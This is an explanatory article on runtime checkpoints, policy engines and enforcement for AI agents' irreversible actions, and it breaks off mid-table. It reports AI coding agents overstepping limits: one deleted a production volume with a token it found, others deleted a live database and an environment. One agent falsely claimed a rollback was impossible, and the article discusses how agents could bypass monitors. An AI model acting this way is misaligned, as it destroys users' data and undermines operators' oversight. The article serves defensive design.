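# Runtime checkpoints for irreversible and approval-required actions by AI agents

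## What a checkpoint is and where it can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another and other software carries them out. A runtime checkpoint is a point in the agent's run where that software must get a decision before continuing: allow the proposed action, deny it, or hold it until someone approves. Many agent frameworks also use "checkpoint" to mean a stored copy of a paused run, which is better called a saved state. Checkpoints matter most for actions that nobody can undo and actions that an organisation wants a person to approve first.

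### From proposal to effect

Suppose someone asks an agent to free disk space in a company's cloud account. The model receives the request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. It first generates a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, to list the storage volumes. The runtime, which is the program around the model, receives the call, queries the cloud provider and adds the answer to the conversation. The model then picks a large volume that no server seems to be using and generates a second tool call, which names the deletion tool and gives the volume's identifier as its argument.

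At that moment nothing has happened to the volume. The model has only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is explicit that the model never runs anything itself: it emits a request, other code performs the operation, and the result flows back. The volume disappears when the runtime passes the call on. (An agent's deletion at the company PocketOS, the first case in the next section, took this form.)

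A checkpoint belongs between the request and the deletion, but someone has to build it. The ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools whenever Claude calls them, so developers who want human approval have to write their own loop. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has no built-in step that checks a policy before a call runs. An application can hold only the calls that it carries out itself. Anthropic's client tools run in the developer's application, so it can hold calls to them, but server tools such as web search run elsewhere.

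### Irreversible actions and approval-required actions

Whether deleting the volume is irreversible depends on the account as well as the command. For years, *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that a deleted volume could not be recovered unless the owner had made a snapshot of it. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) then announced that owners could recover deleted volumes, along with their permissions, until a retention period ends. According to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, this protection applies only where the owner has created retention rules. An identical call can therefore be recoverable in one account and permanent in another, and nothing in the call shows which.

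An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost in the setting where the agent takes it. A file deleted under version control can be restored from the history, but the only backup cannot be restored once it is deleted. Deleting a sent email from the outbox does not undo its effect on a recipient who has read it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines irreversible actions in nearly the same way, as those for which no compensating action exists or the cost of one is prohibitive. It also usefully distinguishes the agent's own context, which can always be rolled back by cutting off the end of the conversation, from the world, which can be rolled back only in part.

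Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full. The party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. From these they build a five-level scale:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
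|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing; the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1 | Writing back the recorded prior state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further action, at bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act autonomously |

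Their experiments give reason to distrust undo commands. When a second person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's starting copy erased that person's work in all eight test cases. Undoing a Git commit made during a pending merge restored the files but lost the record of the merge. The labels are also unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft classes for 536 tools. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the other 73, 67 were more severe. Their classifier puts any call it does not recognise in R4, which seems right given the quality of the labels.

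An action is approval-required if the policy, the set of rules used to reach a verdict, forbids it until a named reviewer has agreed. This property is separate from irreversibility. A large payment may need a manager's consent even if the bank would refund it. An entry in a log that nobody can edit is irreversible, but no reasonable policy would require a manager to approve each entry. Waghmare and Sufi also don't use reversibility as a proxy for severity or authorization, since an action that can be compensated may do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

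Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic drew 998,481 random calls from its public API and had Claude classify each from its surrounding context. The figure is best read as about one in a hundred, because it covers one provider, counts long coding sessions heavily, and mixes real work with security tests. Claude also had to infer reversibility from the context it could see, which usually doesn't include details like a cloud account's retention rules.

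Even so, the number matters for design. If 8 of 1,000 calls are irreversible, a check that catches all 8 but wrongly stops 5% of the rest would interrupt about 50 harmless calls.

### Reaching a verdict and enforcing it

The answer at a checkpoint is the verdict. Working it out is one job, and making it stick is another. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write each policy $j$ as a function

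$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent, $P_i$ the steps it has taken so far, $s^*$ the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ whatever the organisation knows across all its agents. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. A policy engine then combines the policies into one score,

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j),$$

and a decision rule turns the score into an intervention. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. An approval policy, for instance, returns 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and no approval appears among its earlier steps. A single 1 pushes $v_i$ to 1. (With scores in between, the product is a true probability only if violations of the different policies are independent, which for overlapping rules they often won't be.)

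A policy engine can prevent a deletion only if the system holds the action until the engine decides. An engine that reads the logs afterwards may judge the deletion correctly, but the volume is already gone. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the engine only answers queries, while a separate monitor holds the action and either releases it to the tool or blocks it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) defines mediation the same way. The system intercepts and evaluates an operation before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent can choose not to consult the policy engine, and enforced if no action can run without passing through it.

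### Five places for the rule

A rule such as "do not delete any volume without approval" can go in the prompt, the model's training, the runtime, a gateway in front of the tools, or the storage service.

A rule in the prompt fails if the agent proposes the call anyway. The agent may overlook the rule, misread it, or follow contrary instructions planted in a web page it has read (prompt injection). *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies. They can still reduce violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested 300 risky cases in which the model could not see facts that decided whether an action was permitted, and putting the policy in the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. *AIRGuard* (2026) is more informative because it tested its rules both in the prompt and at runtime. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no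 defence, 17% with the rules in the prompt, and 4% with the full runtime guard, which also blocked 6% of harmless work by the paper's measure.

Developers can also train the model to follow the rule. The rule then applies even when nobody remembered to write it down, but it fails under much the same condition, when the model misjudges the situation and proposes the call with no further check to stop it. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when a task is unclear. In its February study, when Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped by itself, 11% of the stops were to request approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and presents this training as a complement to permission systems.

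A rule in the runtime works without the model's cooperation. To get past it, the agent would have to reach the deletion by a route that the runtime doesn't check, or change the check. Many agents have a tool that runs arbitrary commands, which makes the first easier. *Tether* (2026) observes that existing monitors assume structured calls whose meaning is known in advance, and that shell commands break this assumption. A script that deletes a volume, for example, can reach the runtime as a request to run a script. *Kairos* (2026) adds more generally that monitors at this layer receive only the actions an agent declares. Kaptein and colleagues accept that, for agents able to run code, enforced interception is "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". One remedy is to check at a lower level. AgentBouncer and Tether inspect the requests that running programs make to the operating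 system, and Kairos controls every channel in and out of an isolated environment.

To block the second route, changing the check, a system has to keep control of the check away from the agent. *Agenra* (2026), for example, lets the agent submit calls for execution but not alter the policy or issue approvals. A runtime rule can also fail without any evasion, because the verdict is wrong. When *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) used three existing models as outside judges of proposed calls, attacks still succeeded in roughly 10% to 17% of episodes.

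A gateway is a separate program between the agent and the tool servers. In Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, the gateway evaluates each call before a tool server receives it and can allow it, deny it or require approval. Several agents can share one gateway, and an agent that tampers with its own runtime does not affect the gateway. The agent could still get around the rule if it had a working credential for the storage service and an open network path to it. It could also do the damage through a series of calls that are each permitted. Microsoft says that the toolkit judges each call separately and does not yet detect when a series of them is harmful. Kaptein and colleagues give the standard example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails an outsider.

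Last, the storage service itself can enforce a retention rule, which applies whether the deletion comes through a tool call, a script or a stolen credential. To bypass the rule, the agent would have to find a volume it doesn't cover or have the authority to remove it. AWS's *Protect your resources from unintended deletions through Rule Lock for Recycle Bin* describes a lock against removal. The service receives a valid credential and a deletion request, but no information that the user only wanted some disk space. A retention period makes a mistaken deletion recoverable without the service having to detect the mistake.

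In practice developers combine these. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems in April 2026 and found limits on the agent's scope in 16, approval at runtime in 15 and user-written policies in 14. The last figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because many of those policies are prompts, written in plain-language files, that the model is trusted to obey.

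### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Engineers worked out what a binding check requires half a century ago, for shared mainframes. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer, and had to assume that a legitimate user might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building on a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because tampering destroys its validity. It must always be invoked, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because nobody has grounds for calling the system secure without establishing that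 the mechanism works in all cases.

Anderson's example of failure was Honeywell's GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but lifted that restriction while the operating system was working on that user's behalf. Any checking was then left to the operating system, which, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify.

Today's agents run into both problems. A runtime that checks declared tool calls but not what a script does afterwards is not always invoked. The size requirement is a problem for any system that uses a classifier (a model that judges proposed actions), because developers can test a neural network on many thousands of cases without showing that the tests were complete. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic policies for the related reason that an auditor should be able to reproduce the verdict. Anderson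 also excluded some things from the concept, including the positive identification of users. For agents, the corresponding gap is that even a flawless monitor would act on an approval from the wrong person.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned this kind of experience into design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires that every access to every object be checked for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Agent designers are under heavy pressure to reuse results this way. AgentBouncer, for example, stores its model's verdicts for the rest of the run and can extend a permission from one resource to everything under the same parent.

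Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. They argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. For the storage account, a runtime with a list of forbidden deletion commands will allow the one command its author forgot, while a runtime with a list of permitted commands will stop it.

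The same choice arises when the check itself breaks down, because the policy engine crashes, the reviewer never answers or the classifier returns something unreadable. A checkpoint fails closed if it then refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action run. With failing closed, an outage in the policy engine halts every agent that depends on it, including those doing harmless work. A developer might reasonably choose to fail open for a call that only lists volumes. If the checkpoint for the deletion fails open, however, the deletion can run unchecked whenever the check is down.

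## PocketOS, Replit and Amazon Kiro: destructive actions that no checkpoint stopped

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. There had been two similar incidents the year before. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform where people build apps by chatting with a model, deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment behind one of the company's cloud services. In each case, written rules or normal procedures existed, but no check outside the model stopped the action.

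### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

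To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has authority. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. By Crane's count, the whole thing took nine seconds. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished.

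Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms rebuild their records from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

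*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API handled its request like one from any other program.

Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS lost, mostly because they date from different days. Crane's long post, which reports a three-month gap in the data, describes the position on 25 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a second post, from 27 April, in which Crane says that Railway's chief executive has just told him the data are recovered. Railway confirmed the restoration in an email to Live Science for its article *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The data therefore came back after three days, but only Railway has said that every record was restored. Abdelwahab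 writes that the customer has "all their data", while Crane doesn't say in his short message whether the recovery was complete.

Railway could do this because it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab adds that the API deletion had also spread to the records of the ordinary backups, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane therefore reasonably believed they were gone. In hindsight, the deletion belongs in class R3 of Waghmare and Sufi's scale, where recovery takes an outside party and open-ended effort, but nobody at PocketOS could have known that on the Friday.

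### Instructions that no software enforced

The agent had been given safety rules. Crane had written some into the project's configuration, and Cursor's system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model, contains more. One rule prohibited destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user explicitly requested them.

All of this was text for the model to read. The model generated the deletion request anyway, and as far as Crane's account shows, nothing compared the request with the rules before it reached Railway. Railway's API confirmed that the token was valid and had the necessary authority.

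A policy engine that strictly enforced only the Git rule would still have let the call through, because Git manages versions of source code and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a Git command. A sensible human reader would see that the rule's purpose covers the volume too, and one might hope the model would as well, but the purpose has to be spelled out for software to enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions.

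Cursor also advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop shell commands or tool calls before they damage production. The biggest gap in the account is why these didn't stop the deletion. Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had turned them on, or whether his copy of Cursor ran shell commands without his approval. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The deletion operation appeared by name in the agent's request, so a runtime that held such requests for approval would have given someone a good chance to refuse. The check may have been missing, switched off or faulty.

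A fault is a real possibility. Crane recalls that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Plan Mode is meant to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. In that incident, a user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands.

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants enforcement in the API gateway, the token system and the code that handles destructive requests. He seems clearly right about this case, but his post can't show how often such instructions work, and people rarely report the deletions that a prompt prevented. A prompt that prevents 99 out of 100 bad deletions is still worth having.

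### What the agent's confession is worth

Crane later asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. The reply contained quotations from the rules, a statement that the model had guessed instead of checking, and a list of the principles it had violated. Crane presents this as testimony from "the agent on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The runtime sent the model the conversation so far, including the deletion and the demand for an explanation, and the model generated text that plausibly followed. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the deletion request.

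The model would probably have written a similar apology whether it had mistaken the production volume for a staging one, recognised the danger but given the rule too little weight, or taken the rule to cover only Git. The apology is therefore little help to an investigator trying to work out which of these happened. Futurism cautioned for a similar reason that Crane's account depends heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and isn't wholly reliable.

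Other records can confirm some of the reply. The configuration files show which rules existed, and the conversation shows whether anyone requested a deletion, but no record can confirm that the model "guessed". The reply's claim that the model violated every principle it was given is also too broad, since the one rule the reply quotes at length was about Git. A better way to find the cause would be to rerun the same conversation many times, changing one thing at a time (such as the wording of the rule or the name of the volume), and count how often the deletion recurs.

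### A token that reached further than the checks

Others replied that Crane had left a powerful key where the agent could access it. A user named sungkhum asked in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether the company would fix its infrastructure. Another user answered that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the loss partly on a decision to give an AI agent access to production.

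The criticism is partly fair, because Crane had put the token on a disk that the agent could read. But he had assigned the agent a task in staging, and by his account he did not know that a token for managing domains could affect production data. The criticism also supports his larger argument, because keeping a key away from an agent is a control outside the model.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", with full powers over everything. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or a single project, down to one environment within it, and that Crane's was the broadest kind, which covered his whole account. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and made it easiest to end up with too much access.

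Both accounts can be mostly true, because the narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. The difference matters here. A token for managing a company's web domains will usually have to work in production, since that is where the customers are. Had Crane's token worked only in the production environment but for every operation there, it could still have deleted the production volume. (Railway does offer finer permissions to outside apps that act for a user.)

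The earliest control that would have stopped the deletion is a token limited to domain operations. Railway would then have refused the request, regardless of the model's reasoning about the mismatch. Neither side describes such a token for command-line use, so Crane's best option at the time was probably to store his existing token where the agent couldn't read it.

Railway had built checks for agents. Its own assistant stages every destructive operation for the user to review. Its MCP server gives outside agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived access to the projects that the user picks. Abdelwahab concludes from these limits that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can be true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway, and the agent at PocketOS found an account-wide token on the disk.

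### Delay and confirmation at the resource

Railway itself could still have prevented the loss. A volume deleted in its dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API was erased immediately and permanently. Railway's staff knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's forum, an employee explained that the recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

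After the PocketOS case, it extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups. Had those delays been in place, Crane could have undone the damage himself within minutes of noticing it.

Crane asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving through a separate channel such as text message or email. Typing the name would not meet that standard, because the agent had already supplied the volume's identifier and could presumably have supplied its name as easily. A message to a person would work better, as long as the agent can't access that person's phone or inbox. Requiring confirmation would disrupt ordinary automation, though. Deployment scripts call the same API, perhaps at night, and Abdelwahab points out that they have always relied on authenticated requests running immediately.

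A delay lets those scripts carry on, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon. Crane's customers were open on Saturday, and he knew at once, but a company that closes for the weekend might not find out until Monday, after the delay has ended.

The delay also covers less than Abdelwahab's assurance that "this issue can't happen moving forward" might suggest. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a production database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS got. The customer was told these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps safeguards for events at that level. An agent with a database password can delete the data without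 deleting the volume, so the 48-hour delay never applies. Protecting against that requires backups of the database's contents or a database account that cannot delete data.

### Replit: a freeze stated in conversation

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. By SaaStr's count, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

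Software teams usually enforce a freeze by setting the code repository or deployment system to refuse changes until someone lifts it. SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit, so Lemkin's freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation. Even the eleventh warning was only more text for the model to take into account. Repeating the instruction may have made the model more likely to obey, but in a project of over 100 hours, an early instruction can also be lost when software shortens the conversation.

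The design of the database did more harm than the missing freeze. Replit used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr says its team never imagined. An agent building an app needs to create, change and delete test records all day, and in a shared database, the same permission let it delete live records. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the database. The often repeated detail that it "panicked" comes from the agent's own explanation and is no more trustworthy than the confession at PocketOS.

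The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway. The agent had sounded confident, although according to SaaStr it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and said Lemkin had blithely accepted the agent's false claim. Lemkin admitted to Fortune that he should have challenged it. A checkpoint policy that treats irreversible actions differently depends on identifying them correctly, and the platform's records of what it can restore are a much better source for that than the agent's claims.

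Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The Stack quotes him as saying the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases over the weekend "to prevent this categorically". He also promised staging environments and a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the code. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes a system that saves a project's entire state and can restore an earlier one. Replit calls these saved states checkpoints, but they help only after the damage is done. Replit also made its documentation available to the agent.

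Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation of development and production databases began as a beta feature. According to Replit's documentation, the two are now also hosted separately. Production databases run on Neon, an outside service, while development databases have run on Replit's own infrastructure since December 2025.

Separate environments are the earliest control that would have saved Lemkin's data. Even if the agent had misread the empty queries and run the same commands, it would have destroyed only test records. This protection would not have depended on anyone recognising the commands as dangerous or on the model interpreting the freeze correctly.

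The separation covers only the databases that Replit provides. Replit tells users in its documentation to check an app's stored secrets for connection details they added themselves, because the app may be using a different database. If those details give access to a database of live customer data, an agent working on the app could presumably reach it, much as the PocketOS agent reached Crane's volume.

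SaaStr's doubt that the planning mode enforces a freeze seems a little harsh. A mode that removes the agent's ability to change anything does enforce a freeze while it is on and working properly. The bug in Cursor's Plan Mode shows that it's worth testing whether such a mode works. But someone who types "freeze" while the agent is in its ordinary mode gets no more protection than Lemkin did.

### Amazon: an agent with its operator's permissions

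The basic facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December, AWS engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operator, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. A senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

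Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. The claim that Kiro deleted anything rests on anonymous sources, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it, as TechTarget noted in *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Both sides accept that an outage took place in December, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's permissions were wider than they should have been.

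An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", and that users configure which actions it can take. The spokesperson also said the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

Amazon cites both facts in Kiro's defence, but they concern separate controls. The request for authorization determines whether Kiro goes ahead, and the role determines what AWS lets it do. If Kiro was still set to ask first, as it is by default, an engineer must have approved the step that caused the outage. If someone had changed that setting, Kiro may not have asked at all. Amazon's statements don't establish which happened, though the senior employee's remark that the engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the second. No second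 person appears to have reviewed the action in either case.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The role would have let a person do identical damage, but the agent still mattered because, by the newspaper's account, Kiro chose to delete the environment in response to a problem that may have had a milder fix. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon that the company added safeguards only after an outage it blames on a user. Adding them is reasonably consistent with blaming a user, though, since a second reviewer exists to catch users' errors.

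A month later the argument resumed over Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout (Fortune, 2026). Internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI, and that the cause was not AI but a user's error, which Amazon's systems let have a broader impact than it should have (Fortune, 2026). These incidents are weak evidence about agents, because a person may still have handled a change made with AI assistance. But Amazon did again concede that its own controls had failed to contain a mistake.

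A second approver would have been the earliest control to prevent the December outage, provided that person saw what Kiro was about to do. A narrower role might also have stopped the deletion, but someone would first have had to notice that the role was too broad, and according to Amazon, the engineer's permissions were unexpected. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that AWS did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to access by agents.

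A review of access may not prevent a deletion. A colleague could reasonably agree that an engineer needs production access to repair Cost Explorer, before either of them knows that an agent will propose deleting the environment an hour later. That approval would then cover a deletion that no second person had considered. The review can stop the deletion only if the system holds that action and shows it to the reviewer.

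Holding individual actions for review need not be slow when an agent mostly reads data. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team that works on Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms from the systems that serve Kiro's users. In one case, in the middle of the night, the agent put a diagnosis on the ticket in under 14 minutes and left the decision on what to do next to the engineer on call. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require review for the rest, about 3 calls in 100. Diagnosis is an unusually favourable case, though, because an agent that changes code or infrastructure will make many more write calls.

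## Microsoft's Agent Control Specification: what the runtime must do with a verdict

To hold Kiro's deletion until a second engineer approved it, Amazon would have needed a rule that identifies such actions, a point at which the runtime requests a verdict, and a defined response to each verdict. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), published in June 2026, specifies all three. It is the policy layer for version 5.0 of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

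ACS splits the work between an engine, which reaches the verdict, and the runtime, which requests the verdict and carries it out. Microsoft calls the runtime the host. A file called a manifest specifies which policy the engine applies at each point in the agent's run. In its launch post, Microsoft complains that teams currently scatter their rules across prompts, application code and framework plug-ins, so a security team has no single place to read or change them. With a manifest, the security team can review one file, and developers can keep that file when they rewrite the agent in another programming language.

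### Eight intervention points

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide that comes with the engine's code, lists eight checkpoints, which it calls intervention points. The last column below follows from where each one occurs in the run.

| Intervention point | What the policy examines | What a denial can stop only here |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Settings and identity of the session | The whole run, before any request arrives |
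| `input` | The incoming request | A request that should never start the agent's loop |
| `pre_model_call` | Messages, context and tool definitions | Confidential text on its way to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's whole response | A set of tool calls that do harm only in combination, before the first one runs |
| `pre_tool_call` | One tool call, with its arguments | One specific action, while the rest of the response goes ahead |
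| `post_tool_call` | One tool's result | A result on its way back to the agent |
| `output` | The final answer | A harmful or confidential answer on its way to the user |
| `agent_shutdown` | Summary of the session | Very little, since the work is over; it serves logging and audit |

For irreversible actions, `pre_tool_call` matters most, because the engine receives the exact arguments before the tool runs. A denial at `post_tool_call` comes too late to stop a deletion, but it works for some reads. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration bank agent whose policy withholds sensitive customers' records after the read, because the policy needs the customer's risk tier from the tool's result.

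A manifest does not have to attach a policy to all eight points. The example in the launch post attaches one only to `pre_tool_call`.

### One evaluation, step by step

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a small runtime around a tool that sends email. When the agent proposes a message, the evaluation goes as follows:

1. The runtime holds the call and builds a snapshot, a structured record of the situation. It contains the tool call and can also contain the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals.
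2. The runtime submits the snapshot to the engine and names the intervention point. The engine finds the tool's name and arguments at the places the manifest specifies, and adds what the manifest records about the tool.
3. The engine gathers evidence, if the manifest asks for any. A classifier, a language model acting as a judge or an outside service examines the call, and the engine stores each answer under a heading of its own.
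4. The policy runs. Its author will usually have written it in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, or in Cedar, a language from AWS.
5. The engine converts the policy's output into one of five verdicts, with an optional reason and message.
6. The runtime acts on the verdict.

In the tutorial, an ordinary message gets "allow" and goes out. A message that contains a tracking token gets "transform", and the runtime sends a version with the token blacked out. A message to a partner at another company gets "deny", and the tool never runs.

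The tutorial's policy would be a bad starting point for dangerous tools. It allows everything by default and blocks recipients at only one named outside domain, so a message to any other outside domain goes through.

### The duty attached to each verdict

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the project's main documentation page, defines how the runtime responds to each verdict. The runtime may run the call on "allow" or "warn", but on "warn" it also records or displays a warning. On "deny", it must block the call. On "transform", it uses the engine's replacement, such as redacted text, instead of the original. On "escalate", it must send the action to an approval backend (the software that asks a reviewer), and if it has none, it must refuse the action.

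The launch post listed four verdicts and treated redaction as a separate effect, but the version in the toolkit makes "transform" a verdict. A runtime written for the original four could therefore receive a verdict it doesn't recognise. If the action is irreversible, the safe response is to refuse it.

The rule for "escalate" is the most important of the five. Many agents run at night or inside automated jobs, where nobody has set up a way to ask a person. A developer in a hurry might treat "escalate" as a stronger warning and let the call run, which the rule forbids. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a May draft for the toolkit's earlier engine, took a cruder approach. When a policy required human approval, the default check refused the call, and developers had to arrange any approval elsewhere.

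The rule still leaves a lot to the developer. A backend that approves everything automatically would satisfy its wording. There is also the question of what happens if nobody answers. Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, a tutorial on approvals in the toolkit, treats silence as a separate outcome from yes and no, and Microsoft's *Crate agent_control_specification_core*, an index of the engine's code, shows a setting for approvals that time out. For an action nobody can undo, the only sensible setting is refusal. (The runtime also has to store the held call and resume it correctly, which is the subject of the next section.)

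The idea behind the rule already appears in XACML, an access-control language that the standards body OASIS first approved in 2003. A policy in XACML can attach obligations to its decision, such as "permit, and notify the owner". An enforcement point that cannot carry out an obligation must refuse access. ACS applies the same logic to "escalate", because permission then depends on an approval that the runtime may have no way to get.

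Microsoft's list of duties has no such fallback for "transform" or "warn". XACML's rule would be a sensible addition for "transform", because if the runtime can't substitute the redacted message, sending the original would release the token that the policy removed. The case for adding it to "warn" is weaker. Refusing to list storage volumes because the log is full seems excessive, although an organisation that relies on the log to catch mistakes might reasonably want that.

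### One deletion, three verdicts

For the agent asked to free disk space, the company might set three rules for the `delete_volume` tool. The policy denies deletion of any production volume. It escalates deletion of a staging volume, unless the agent created that volume earlier in the same session, in which case it allows the deletion without asking. It returns "deny" by default for anything else.

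The tool call contains only the tool's name and the volume's identifier, so the runtime has to supply the remaining facts. ACS leaves most of the snapshot's contents to the runtime, and the field names here are only examples.

| Verdict | Snapshot fields it depends on | If the runtime omits the field | If the field is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
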